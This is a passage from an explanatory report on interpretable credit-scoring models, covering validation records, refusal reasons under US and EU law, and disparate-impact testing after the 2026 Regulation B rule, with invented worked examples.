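| Changed models | Test old and new versions against outcomes | No specific test |
| Staff overrides | Track them and study the reasons | Not discussed |
| Interpretability measures | Not mentioned | One option for validation |

Orrick suggests banks may want to revise policies built around fixed validation cycles and structural independence. Some of the old requirements were probably excessive for small banks. But a validator who wants a yearly review can no longer tell managers that supervisors expect one, and will have to persuade them that the model needs it.

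### A record for each feature

The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted documentation that would let someone unfamiliar with a model understand how it works, what it assumes and where it fails. That is still a good test of documentation, although the agencies have withdrawn the guidance. Neither version of the guidance describes a record for a single feature, but an additive model is well suited to one because each feature has its own curve.

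Suppose the invented lender has traced the drop in risk above 95% of the credit limit to its offer of lower instalments and has decided to end the offer. Its file might then contain the following entry.

| Item | Entry for use of credit lines |
|---|---|
| Source | Credit bureau: card balances divided by limits. Cards with no recorded limit have their own code |
| Expected effect | Risk rises, more steeply above 80%. Highest minus lowest point: 0.8 to 1.4 |
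| Reason for expecting it | Little is left to borrow in an emergency |
| Learned curve | Rises from −0.40 to +0.82 (±0.10) at 80–95%, then falls to +0.50 (±0.21) |
| People on the unexpected part | 600 of 20,000 borrowers |
| Evidence | 240 of the 600 accepted lower instalments. 8% of them defaulted, against 25% of the others |
| Verdict | The drop will not last once the offer ends |
| Action | Last step raised to +0.82. Original curve kept on file |
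| Effect on log loss above 95% | Worse while the offer lasts (0.474 to 0.483), better afterwards (0.577 to 0.563, estimated) |
| Proposed by | Model developer |
| Approved by | Validator, after checking approval rates by group |
| Look again if | The offer resumes, or the default rate above 95% leaves the range 20–27% |
| Wording in refusal letters | Proportion of credit limits in use |

The margins after the last two heights are 95% ranges, calculated with the standard-error formula used earlier to test the drop. The expected effect comes from the credit officers' original sheet, and nobody should update it afterwards. The condition for looking again is the part people are most likely to leave out.

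In the 2011 guidance, the agencies advised banks to run the original and adjusted versions of a model side by side. If the adjusted version did not do better, they thought it probably needed more work before it replaced the original. The edited curve would fail that test for as long as the offer lasted, so the entry has to state which conditions each log loss figure describes.

The lender should also keep entries for rejected features, so that a new developer doesn't put back a feature that the last review removed. Full entries take time to write, so a lender with forty features could write them only for features whose curves surprised someone. According to the 2011 text, developers who know a model well may see little value in documenting it, so the bank has to give them a reason to do it.

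### Comparing the curves after a refit

When the lender refits the model to newer data, every curve changes a little. The validator needs to separate changes in how a feature affects risk from changes caused by a different mix of applicants or by chance.

The mix matters because each curve averages zero over the applicants. In the original data, a quarter of applicants had a recent missed payment, which put the two steps of that curve at +0.9 and −0.3. Suppose the share rises to 40%, but a missed payment still adds 1.2 to the log-odds. The steps become +0.72 and −0.48, and the baseline rises by 0.18 to compensate. Every prediction stays the same, although both steps have moved. The validator avoids a false alarm by centring the old and new curves on the same group of applicants before comparing them.

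Here is how the curve for credit line use might look after refitting the model on a new set of 20,000 borrowers. Both versions show the learned curve before any edits.

| Share of limit used | Old curve | New curve | Change | Change that chance could explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | −0.40 | −0.45 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| 20–40% | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.04 | 0.13 |
| 40–60% | +0.20 | +0.21 | +0.01 | 0.15 |
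| 60–80% | +0.40 | +0.65 | +0.25 | 0.15 |
| 80–95% | +0.82 | +0.80 | −0.02 | 0.15 |
| Above 95% | +0.50 | +0.43 | −0.07 | 0.29 |

The last column is 1.96 times the standard error of the difference between the two fits. Only the step at 60–80% has changed by more than that. The average change, weighted by the number of borrowers, is 0.06, so a validator who looked only at the average would miss the shift in that step. If the lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 20%, a borrower in that band who is average on everything else goes from approval to refusal, because their predicted risk rises from 17% to 21%.

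Refitting the model also erases hand edits. In the final row, the drop above 95% is back because the refit learned it again from borrowers who had received the offer. The lender has to apply the edit again or decide that it is no longer needed, and the person doing the refit will know about the edit only from the record.

Between refits, which may be a year or more apart, the lender can watch the curves by comparing predicted and actual default rates at each step. The 2011 guidance also recommended studying overrides, the cases in which staff reverse the model's decision. If overrides often improved results, the agencies took this as a sign that the model needed revision. In an additive model, the lender can look for the curve responsible. For instance, credit officers might keep approving refused applicants who have lived at one address for 25 years, and those applicants might keep repaying.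 The lender would then start by checking the end of the address curve.

### When a vendor withholds the model

A bank or hospital that buys a model may never see its curves. The Federal Reserve accepts that vendors may keep their code, data and methods private, but says the same principles apply. A bank should understand the vendor's design and development data, and should keep checking the model's performance for as long as the model is in use. In the 2011 text, the agencies went further and told banks to require evidence of how the vendor had developed and tested the product, and a clear statement of its limitations. Where a vendor withheld details, the agencies expected banks to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking.

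For sensitivity analysis, the validator changes one input at a time and records the score. For example, the validator might vary the debt-to-income ratio on one application from 10% to 60% and plot the scores to see how the ratio affects that applicant, then do the same for other applicants. If the model is additive, all the plots have the same shape on the log-odds scale and differ only in height. Different shapes mean that the ratio interacts with other features.

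This works only if the vendor allows enough queries and lets the bank set the inputs. Some credit scores are calculated from a file the vendor holds, so the bank can't change one item and ask for a new score. The bank can still benchmark the product by fitting its own EBM to past applicants and looking for groups on which the two models disagree. A disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong, so the bank has to compare both models' predictions with whether the borrowers repaid.

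Querying a model can find large faults, as Liu and Yang's audit of stroke models showed, but it can't replace the vendor's account of where the data came from. An outsider could see that the pneumonia model's curve for missing heart rates looked odd, but only someone with access to the records could have found out why. The bank can ask for that information most easily before it signs the contract. The 2011 guidance also advised having a plan in case the vendor stops supporting the model or goes out of business.

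### British and European documentation rules

Britain's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, has had its own model-risk principles in force since May 2024. They apply to banks permitted to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. The authority expects each bank to make a named senior manager accountable for the whole framework. Banks must also grade their models by complexity, and for newer methods the grade can reflect how interpretable the model is. The authority encourages banks to apply suitable controls to important rule-based calculations as well, which the new American definition leaves out. Like the US agencies, it does not require models to be interpretable.

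The European Union has gone further than other jurisdictions in making documentation a legal requirement. Its AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. The developer of a high-risk system must prepare technical documentation before putting it on the market and keep it for ten years. This documentation must cover the main design choices and assumptions, the origin of the training data, how the system was tested, and any later changes. The system must also record events automatically while it runs, and the developer must give users enough information to interpret its output. A bank can keep these documents with those it already holds under financial law.

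An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties for credit scoring until 2 December 2027. They differ from the American guidance mainly in that a company can be fined for ignoring them. The feature record above would supply much of the material on design choices and testing, but the Act also requires information on matters such as human oversight and cybersecurity.

### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

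The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require all US lenders, not only banks, to give reasons for refusing credit. This requirement long predates lenders' use of machine learning. A lender must tell the applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either give the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach the required score or did not meet the lender's internal standards is not enough.

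The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, explains the details in its official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*. Several of its points bear directly on a scoring model:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough.
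- The lender can't leave out a principal reason because its connection with creditworthiness is unclear.

The last point gives lenders a practical reason to review their curves. If the curve for years at address turned upward after twenty years, an applicant who had lived in the same house for 25 years could receive a letter giving length of residence as a reason for refusal. The letter would be accurate, and the lender would have to defend it.

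The CFPB also warns that a lender does not explain a refusal by telling applicants it used a credit report, or by listing the factors that lowered their credit score, even though a separate law requires that list. A lender that uses a vendor's model to refuse people therefore needs the vendor to supply accurate reasons for every decision.

### Working out applicant A's reasons

Applicant A's predicted risk is 50%, far above the lender's 20% limit. Anyone can read A's contributions from the four curves. But a reason for refusal compares A with somebody, so the lender has to choose whom before it can decide which reasons to give.

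The CFPB's interpretation describes two acceptable methods. The lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for either all applicants or those who only just passed, and then give the factors on which the applicant did worst by comparison. The contributions in the invented model already measure the distance from the average applicant. For the second method, suppose that people who only just pass have an average score of −1.4 (a predicted risk of 19.8%), that 40% of them recently missed a payment, and that many have large debts relative to their income. Their average contributions are +0.18 for missed payments, +0.35 for debt-to-income ratio, +0.05 for use of credit lines and +0.02 for years at address. Subtracting these from A's contributions gives the third column of the table.

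Some lenders might instead measure how far an applicant falls short of the best possible value of each feature. The last column shows the results if the lowest points of the four curves are −0.3, −0.3, −0.4 and −0.2.

| Feature | Compared with all applicants | Compared with people who just passed | Compared with the best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent missed payment | 0.90 | 0.72 | 1.20 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
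| Use of credit lines | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Years at address | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

The missed payment comes first in every column, but the second reason depends on the comparison group. When A is compared with all applicants, it is the debt-to-income ratio. When A is compared with people who barely passed, it is use of credit lines, because many of those people also had heavy debts and still got a loan. A letter with two reasons would therefore give A a different second problem to work on depending on which of the two approved methods the lender had chosen, even though the model, the applicant and the decision are the same.

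Comparing with the best value leaves A's order unchanged, but it can change another applicant's. For example, an applicant might have contributions of +0.25 from the debt-to-income ratio and +0.20 from use of credit lines when compared with the average, so debt comes first. Compared with the best values, the contributions are 0.55 and 0.60, so credit lines come first. The CFPB accepts other methods only if their results are substantially similar to those of one of the two it describes. Any method will select much the same features from a model with four, but the choice of method can determine which features appear in the letter when the model has forty.

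The reference group can also change over time. If 60% of all applicants had recently missed a payment, A's missed payment would be only 0.48 worse than average, and the debt-to-income ratio would become the main reason for the refusal. The CFPB allows lenders to calculate the averages either when they develop the system or while they use it, so the lender should record which group it chose and when.

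The lender must also decide how to divide a feature pair's contribution between the two features. Suppose the model added another 0.3 for people with both a missed payment and heavy use of credit lines. If the lender divides this equally, as Shapley values do, the contribution from use of credit lines rises to 0.55 against the average, still below that of the debt-to-income ratio. If the lender assigns all of it to use of credit lines, that contribution rises to 0.7 and exceeds that of the debt-to-income ratio. Equally accurate models can also produce different letters because of concurvity.

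A readable model is still useful for this purpose. The lender can calculate the figures exactly, and a validator can repeat the calculation and see how each choice of reference group changes them. A lender using a black box has to choose a reference group too, and must also show that its explanation method describes the model correctly.

### Black boxes and the withdrawn circulars

The CFPB reported in *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) that some car lenders had not checked whether their methods for choosing the reasons for a refusal gave accurate results. These lenders' scoring models sometimes used more than a thousand variables. Examiners told the lenders to test the methods, and they responded with new procedures and reports on their tests, which the CFPB was still reviewing in January 2025. The CFPB did not say how many of the refusal letters had been wrong.

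The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that a lender using complex algorithms could not excuse a missing or vague reason by pointing out that its technology was too complicated to understand. The lender could use a post-hoc explanation but had to be able to validate its accuracy. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) stated that lenders could not simply tick the nearest item on the checklist of common reasons in the regulation's sample forms if that item did not describe the real reason.

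The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It gave the general reasons that it wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and that it was cutting back its enforcement. It also said that much of its past guidance went beyond the law, but did not identify any error in these two circulars. The notice left open the possibility that it would reinstate some of the documents. In April 2026, the law firm Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both circulars as withdrawn.

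The circulars explained duties that come from the Act, the regulation and the official interpretation, so withdrawing them did not remove those duties. The interpretation still requires that reasons accurately describe the factors scored, and the 2026 rule that removed disparate impact from Regulation B left that requirement in place. But lenders no longer have a clear statement of how the CFPB applies it to post-hoc explanations. The CFPB is also less likely to check whether they comply, though other federal agencies and the states can still enforce consumer law.

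### What the EU's top court requires

European law gives people a broader right to an explanation. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The agency that produces the score may therefore have to provide the explanation.

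In a February 2025 ruling on the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court described what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the agency's automated assessment rated the customer's finances as too weak. The Court held that the customer was entitled to learn which personal data the agency had used and how, in a concise form that an ordinary person could understand. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. The Court suggested that it could be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result.

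The agency had argued that its methods were trade secrets. The Court ruled that a company cannot decide this for itself. If a company believes an explanation would reveal protected information, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

The AI Act includes another right to an explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people can ask the organisation using a high-risk system to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. This right applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, argues that the GDPR takes precedence wherever its own right to an explanation applies. In lending, the newer right may therefore matter mostly when a human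 makes the final decision with a model's help. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by a federation of consumer groups, argues that such explanations must let people challenge the result.

Sending applicant A the model's four curves would probably not satisfy the Court, even though they describe the model completely. The lender would do better to use the curves to work out what would have changed the decision. Without the missed payment, A's score would fall by 1.2 and the predicted risk would be 23%, still above the limit of 20%. If A had also used 40–60% of the available credit instead of 60–80%, the score would fall by a further 0.2 and the risk would be 19.8%, low enough for approval. A would learn much more from this than an American letter has to include, but only about how the model would score someone with those records.

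## How is a transparent model tested for discrimination?

A lender can give every refused applicant an accurate reason and still refuse one group far more often than another. In 2026 the CFPB changed the US rules on what a comparison between groups can prove.

### The law since the 2026 rule

From 1977, Regulation B recognized an "effects test" for disparate impact. A lender could defend a practice with a disparate impact by showing that it met a legitimate business need, unless a less disparate practice could reasonably meet that need just as well. The CFPB removed the test in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule published on 22 April and in force since 21 July, and stated that the Act does not provide for it. Disparate treatment is still illegal, and so is deliberately using a neutral-looking feature as a proxy to favour or disfavour a group.

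The dispute is mainly about the Act's wording, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. The CFPB argues that this phrase does not refer to the effects of a lender's actions. It contrasts the Act with the Fair Housing Act, which forbids sellers and landlords to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The Supreme Court relied on those words in 2015 when it held that the housing law covers disparate impact. The CFPB also worries that lenders who fear liability for unequal results will start to consider race when they design their policies.

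The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on 27 May, replies that the Supreme Court used the phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact, and that Congress had *Griggs* in mind. Congress also rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination. Other opponents pointed the CFPB to a section of the Fair Housing Act on home loans, which the Supreme Court held covers disparate impact even though it has no wording about effects. The CFPB answered that the Court had barely explained that conclusion and had relied on an earlier case about a law with effects wording close by, which the credit law lacks. The ruling on the home loan section is probably the hardest precedent for the CFPB to explain away, because the section's wording is so close to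 the credit law's.

Two of the plaintiffs in the May lawsuit, BLDS and SolasAI, help lenders test for discrimination and say they have already lost work because of the rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second lawsuit on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, the plaintiffs in the first case did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case continues, and the two sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027. A decision in that case is therefore unlikely before next year, and the losing side is likely to appeal, according to the same blog.

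Federal supervisors are also checking less for discrimination. The OCC has removed references to disparate impact from its guidance and deferred its fair-lending examinations, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

### What other laws still cover

The Fair Housing Act still covers disparate impact in mortgages and other home loans. The US housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but a repeal would not undo the Supreme Court's decision. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, applicants have to rely on state law. The NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. NCLC, a consumer-law organization, represents the plaintiffs in the October lawsuit.

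Fourteen state attorneys general announced in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including those in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). But lenders are contesting state rules too. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued New Jersey on 3 September over a disparate-impact rule adopted the previous December. The association complains that the rule lets a claimant rely on census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and that it requires a home lender to prove that no less discriminatory method would have served its purpose (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

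A single feature can lead to a discrimination claim. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender whose model had used the average default rate of former students at the applicant's college. The attorney general alleged that this feature made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than White applicants to be refused or offered worse terms, and that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact. The settlement also covered other practices, including automatic refusals based on immigration status.

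A lender that operates nationwide therefore still has reasons to test its models for discrimination. Some trade groups that supported the CFPB's rule expected other laws to require these tests, so they asked the agency to confirm that lenders could keep estimating applicants' race to run them.

### Four measures of disparity

Suppose the invented lender has 1,000 recent applicants from a protected group and 4,000 from a comparison group. It refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 20%, so it approves 590 applicants in the protected group and 3,080 in the comparison group. The average score is −1.6 in the protected group and −2.1 in the comparison group, and the standard deviation of all the scores is 1.0.

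| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse impact ratio (AIR) | Protected approval rate / comparison approval rate | 0.59 / 0.77 = 0.77 |
| Difference in approval rates | Comparison rate − protected rate | 77% − 59% = 18 points |
| Standardized mean difference | (Protected average score − comparison average score) / standard deviation | 0.5 / 1.0 = 0.50 |
| False positive ratio | Protected false positive rate / comparison false positive rate | 0.34 / 0.19 = 1.8 |

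Under a common rule of thumb borrowed from employment law, an AIR below 0.80 is a warning sign. An AIR of 0.77 would fail this test, but the result doesn't establish whether the lender has broken the law.

A false positive here is an applicant the model refuses who would have repaid. Suppose 800 people in the protected group would repay and the model refuses 272 of them, or 34%. In the comparison group, it refuses 650 of the 3,440 who would repay, or 19%. In practice, the lender has to calculate these rates from past borrowers, who may be safer than applicants in general.

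The first two measures depend on where the lender sets its limit. This table uses the same model and applicants, and assumes that scores in each group follow a bell curve.

| Highest risk accepted | Protected approved | Comparison approved | AIR | Protected refusal rate / comparison refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 46% | 0.59 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 59% | 77% | 0.77 | 1.8 |
| 30% | 78% | 90% | 0.87 | 2.2 |

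Raising the limit to 30% would bring the AIR safely above 0.80 without changing any of the model's curves. But the protected group's refusal rate would then be more than twice the comparison group's, a worse ratio than before. The standardized mean difference is 0.50 at every limit because it uses the scores instead of the decisions. This makes it useful when the lender hasn't yet chosen a limit, or uses the score to set interest rates.

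The lender must also allow for chance. The standard error of the 18-point difference is about 1.7 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. With only 50 applicants in the protected group, the standard error would be about 7 points, and a much smaller true difference could easily produce the same result. With millions of applicants, even a half-point difference that matters little can be statistically significant.

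### Two constrained models on mortgage data

In *A Responsible Machine Learning Workflow with Focus on Interpretable Models*, Gill, Hall, Montgomery and Schmidt calculated all four measures for a set of boosted trees with monotonic constraints and an explainable neural network, both trained on US mortgage records. The models predicted whether a mortgage would be high-priced, with an interest rate well above that of similar loans, so the favourable prediction was that it would not be. The test data included 2,608 Black and 28,361 White borrowers, and 8,301 women and 13,166 men.

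| Groups and measure | Constrained trees | Explainable neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Black and White: AIR | 0.776 | 0.743 |
| Black and White: difference | 18.3 points | 21.4 points |
| Black and White: standardized mean difference | 0.628 | 0.621 |
| Black and White: false positive ratio | 2.10 | 2.45 |
| Women and men: AIR | 0.948 | 0.955 |
| Women and men: difference | 4.1 points | 3.6 points |
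| Women and men: standardized mean difference | 0.084 | 0.105 |
| Women and men: false positive ratio | 1.15 | 1.21 |

The developers restricted both models so that people could understand them, but both still show a disparity, falling below 0.80 for Black borrowers.

Which model looks fairer also depends on the measure. For women, the network does better on the AIR and worse on the standardized mean difference. For Black borrowers, the network has a higher false positive ratio than the trees, even though it wrongly labelled fewer of them as high-priced (29.5%, against 31.5%). Its ratio is higher because the gap between the models is larger for White borrowers (12.0%, against 15.0%). A lender that looked only at the ratio would choose the model that makes more of these mistakes about both groups, so it should record the rates as well.

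These models learned from prices that lenders had charged. If a lender had overcharged Black borrowers, a model that predicted high prices for similar borrowers would count as accurate, so error rates can't reveal unfairness already in the recorded outcome.

Schmidt's firm, BLDS, is one of the plaintiffs in the May lawsuit and has a commercial interest in lenders running such tests. This is relevant to the firm's view of how much testing the law should require, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic.

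### When the lender has no record of race

US mortgage lenders record applicants' race, but the law generally forbids other lenders to ask for it. They estimate it instead, usually by a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines the applicant's surname with their neighbourhood:

probability of group = P(group given surname) × P(area given group) / sum of the same product over all groups

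Suppose, for simplicity, that 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are White. Suppose also that four in every 100,000 Black Americans live in the applicant's neighbourhood, compared with one in every 100,000 White Americans. Multiplying each group's surname share by its neighbourhood rate gives 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for White, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 1.6 / (1.6 + 0.6), or 73%. The lender can then label the applicant Black, or count them as 0.73 of a Black applicant and 0.27 of a White one.

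Errors in the labels usually make groups look more alike than they are. Suppose the invented lender's method labels 1,000 applicants as protected, but 300 of them belong to the comparison group, and 300 people in the protected group carry the comparison label. If the mistakes have nothing to do with creditworthiness, the approval rates will appear to be

protected: 0.70 × 59% + 0.30 × 77% = 64%

comparison: 0.075 × 59% + 0.925 × 77% = 76%

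The AIR appears to be 0.85, which passes the rule of thumb, but the true figure is 0.77, which fails. Using probabilities instead of labels may not correct this error, because part of each protected applicant's refusal still counts towards the comparison group.

The estimated gap can also be too large. BISG identifies Black applicants most reliably in segregated neighbourhoods, where they may be poorer than other Black applicants and refused more often. However, *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) cites recent work suggesting that such estimates can greatly understate racial disparities. The paper's own results were similar with labels and with probabilities, so the choice mattered little there, but both could still be inaccurate. A lender could check its estimates on mortgage applicants, whose race it knows, though they may differ from people who apply for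 credit cards.

### Splitting the gap by feature

None of the four measures shows where a disparity comes from. In an additive model, the gap between the groups' average scores splits exactly into one part for each feature. The baseline is the same for everyone and cancels out, which leaves

gap = sum over features of (average contribution in protected group − average contribution in comparison group)

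For the invented lender, the gap is −1.6 − (−2.1) = 0.50.

| Feature | Protected average | Comparison average | Gap | Share of gap | Share of overall importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent missed payment | +0.08 | −0.02 | 0.10 | 20% | 37% |
| Use of credit lines | +0.08 | −0.02 | 0.10 | 20% | 29% |
| Debt-to-income ratio | +0.08 | −0.02 | 0.10 | 20% | 25% |
| Years at address | +0.16 | −0.04 | 0.20 | 40% | 10% |

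Years at address is the least important feature in the model but accounts for the largest part of the gap. It changes most people's scores very little, but the groups differ greatly in how often they move house. Suppose that 75% of the protected group moved in the past two years, against 12.5% of the comparison group. A missed payment changes the score much more, by 1.2, but the groups differ less in how many people recently missed one, at about 32% of the protected group and 23% of the comparison group. Missed payments therefore contribute 1.2 times that difference, or roughly 0.10, to the gap.

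The parts of the gap can also offset each other. If the protected group had much lower debts, the debt-to-income ratio might contribute −0.20 and bring the total down to 0.20. The address term would still count against that group, so a lender should check what each term contributes even when the overall gap is small.

The split applies to average log-odds, not to the AIR, which depends on how many people in each group are close to the limit. A feature that separates the groups only among very safe applicants adds to the gap in average scores without changing any decision. If the model includes pairs of features, each pair has its own line in the table. Concurvity can shift part of the gap from one curve to a related one, as it does with importance, so the lender should report closely related features together.

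If the lender averages a black box's Shapley values within each group, the differences between the group averages also add up exactly to the gap in average scores. The advantage of an additive model is that each part of the gap comes from one curve, which is the same for everyone. The 0.20 for years at address can only come from differences in how long people have lived at their addresses, and the lender can see which part of the curve produces it. In a black box, two applicants with the same number of years at an address could get different amounts for it.

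### Is the feature a proxy?

If a feature accounts for a large share of the gap, that is a reason to test whether it is a proxy for group membership. The simplest test is to see how well the feature predicts membership. Among the invented lender's applicants who moved in the past two years, 750 of 1,250, or 60%, belong to the protected group. Among the others, only 250 of 3,750 do, or 7%. A missed payment predicts membership much less well, since about 25% of applicants who missed one belong to the protected group, compared with 20% of all applicants.

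Several features together may predict group membership well even if each one alone predicts it poorly. To check this, the lender can train a second model to predict group membership from all the features. An AUC near 0.5 means that the features carry little information about the group. If the second model is also additive, its curves show which features carry the information.

These tests can't show whether the lender has a good reason to use the feature, because a proxy may also predict default. Here are two possible sets of default rates for the same 5,000 people, assuming the lender knows all the outcomes. In both, 20% of the protected group and 14% of the comparison group default.

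| Group | Address only a proxy: recent movers | Address only a proxy: others | Address also predictive: recent movers | Address also predictive: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | 20% | 20% | 21% | 17% |
| Comparison | 14% | 14% | 17.5% | 13.5% |
| Everyone | 17.6% | 14.4% | 19.6% | 13.7% |

In the bottom row, recent movers default more often in both cases, so a model trained without group membership would raise their scores. But in the first case, recent movers default no more often than other borrowers within either group. The feature predicts default only because it helps to identify the protected group, so a safe borrower in that group is scored as riskier because other members default. In the second case, recent movers default more often by four percentage points within each group and by about six overall. Roughly two-thirds of the overall difference is therefore information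 about repayment that group membership does not provide.

With more features, the lender can run the same check by adding group membership to a test copy of the model that it never uses for decisions. A reviewer can then compare the address curves from the two models. If the curve goes flat in the test copy, address was acting as a proxy for group membership. If the curve barely changes, address predicts default for other reasons.

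This test is less reliable when race is estimated. A pure proxy may keep part of its curve because it still carries information about actual race that the estimate missed. Because BISG estimates race partly from the applicant's neighbourhood, a feature that depends on the neighbourhood, such as local house prices, may be more closely related to estimated race than to actual race.

Earnest used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which could plausibly be both a proxy and a predictor. The rate may reflect how well graduates' jobs pay, but a lender that uses it judges each applicant partly by how other people repaid. Under the old effects test, a lender that showed the feature was predictive could still lose if another model would have served the lender's purpose about as well with less disparity.

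Under the CFPB's new rule, the question is whether the lender intended the feature to act as a proxy. Statistical tests cannot establish that alone, but they may still be relevant evidence. One trade group that supported the rule told the CFPB that parts of a disparate-impact analysis could help prove intentional discrimination, for example when a lender adopts a neutral policy for a discriminatory reason.

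### A test based on profit

Approval rates can differ because one group is riskier on average, so a low AIR does not show that a lender treated people of equal risk differently. In a study published in December 2025, Coots and colleagues tried to test for such unequal treatment with data from a large American online lender. They examined 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019 and had all the features the lender used to estimate risk.

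The researchers' test uses an idea from the economist Gary Becker. If a lender prices each loan correctly for its risk, loans to different groups should earn about the same return. A higher return from one group suggests that the lender charged that group too much for its risk. The researchers combined each group's payments and calculated its annual rate of return.

| Group | Annual return |
|---|---|
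| White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Black borrowers | 7.7% |
| Women | 9.1% |
| Men | 8.3% |

By this test, the lender gave Black borrowers and men relatively favourable prices, and women relatively unfavourable ones. An AIR could still show a disadvantage for Black applicants, because a lender can refuse them more often than White applicants while charging those it accepts too little for their risk.

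Default rates would be a poor substitute for returns. Suppose a lender judges risk perfectly and accepts every applicant whose risk of default is below 10%. If most accepted applicants in one group have a risk near 9% and most in another have a risk near 3%, the groups' default rates will differ even though the lender applied the same standard to everyone.

Coots and colleagues considered other explanations for the gaps. One was caution, since a cautious lender wants higher returns from riskier borrowers. This lender did set its targets that way, but Black borrowers and men were among the riskier groups, so its targets for them were higher rather than lower. The gaps also remained when the researchers estimated results as if every approved applicant had accepted the first offer, which suggests that the gaps did not arise because some groups were better at shopping around.

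The likely cause was errors in predicted risk. The lender withheld its own risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained a substitute model on the same features, without race or sex. The substitute underestimated defaults among Black borrowers and slightly overestimated them among women. At any given interest rate, Black borrowers also defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men, so the lender's own model probably made similar errors. These errors may occur because the features omit something that affects repayment, such as whether relatives can help in an emergency.

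Adding estimated race and sex to the substitute model corrected the errors but raised its AUC only from 0.665 to 0.667, so the lender could hardly have detected the problem by checking overall accuracy. With the corrected model, the approval rate would fall by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and rise by 1.5 points for women, and the average interest rate for Black borrowers would rise by 0.8 points. The lender could not legally use that model, because it would treat people differently by race and sex. Coots and colleagues see a conflict between ignoring protected characteristics and charging equally risky people the same price.

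Before the CFPB's new rule, they argued that price gaps unrelated to risk could amount to illegal disparate impact. Under the new Regulation B, an unintended error of this kind would not break the federal credit law, though it might still break a state law.

The profit test covers only loans the lender made. If a lender refused half of its qualified Black applicants at random and charged the rest a fair price, the returns would look equal, but the AIR would show a large disparity. The study also covers only one lender, and because it infers race with BISG, the true gaps between racial groups may be larger than the estimates.

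To find errors like these, the lender has to compare predicted and actual defaults within each group. Reading an additive model's curves would not have exposed them, because each curve could look reasonable to a credit officer and fit the population as a whole while the total score was too high for women. If the lender finds an error, the curves can help it look for the feature responsible, but they can't show a feature that is missing from the model.

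## How is a disparity reduced, and what does transparency contribute?

Years at address accounts for 0.20 of the 0.50 gap between the invented lender's two groups, although it matters less to the predictions than any other feature. The obvious first step is to delete the feature. If the other three curves stay the same, the gap falls to 0.30 and the AIR rises from 0.77 to about 0.86.

### Removing one feature at a time

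Lenders normally refit the model after deleting a feature, and the refit can restore part of the gap. Suppose the lender also records whether applicants rent their homes. The original model's curve for renting was flat because renters defaulted no more often than owners with the same values for the other features. If, in both groups, 90% of recent movers rent, compared with 10% of everyone else, then 75% of renters are recent movers, but only 4% of owners are.

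The address curve made recent movers' scores about 0.32 higher than other people's (the 0.20 gap divided by the 62.5-point difference between the groups in the share of recent movers). Without that curve, the model can recover much of the same pattern from renting, which makes renters' scores about 0.32 × (0.75 − 0.04) = 0.23 higher than owners'. Since 70% of the protected group rents and 20% of the comparison group does, renting now adds 0.23 × 0.50, or 0.11, to the gap.

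| Model | Gap in average log-odds | AIR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Address deleted, other curves unchanged | 0.30 | 0.86 |
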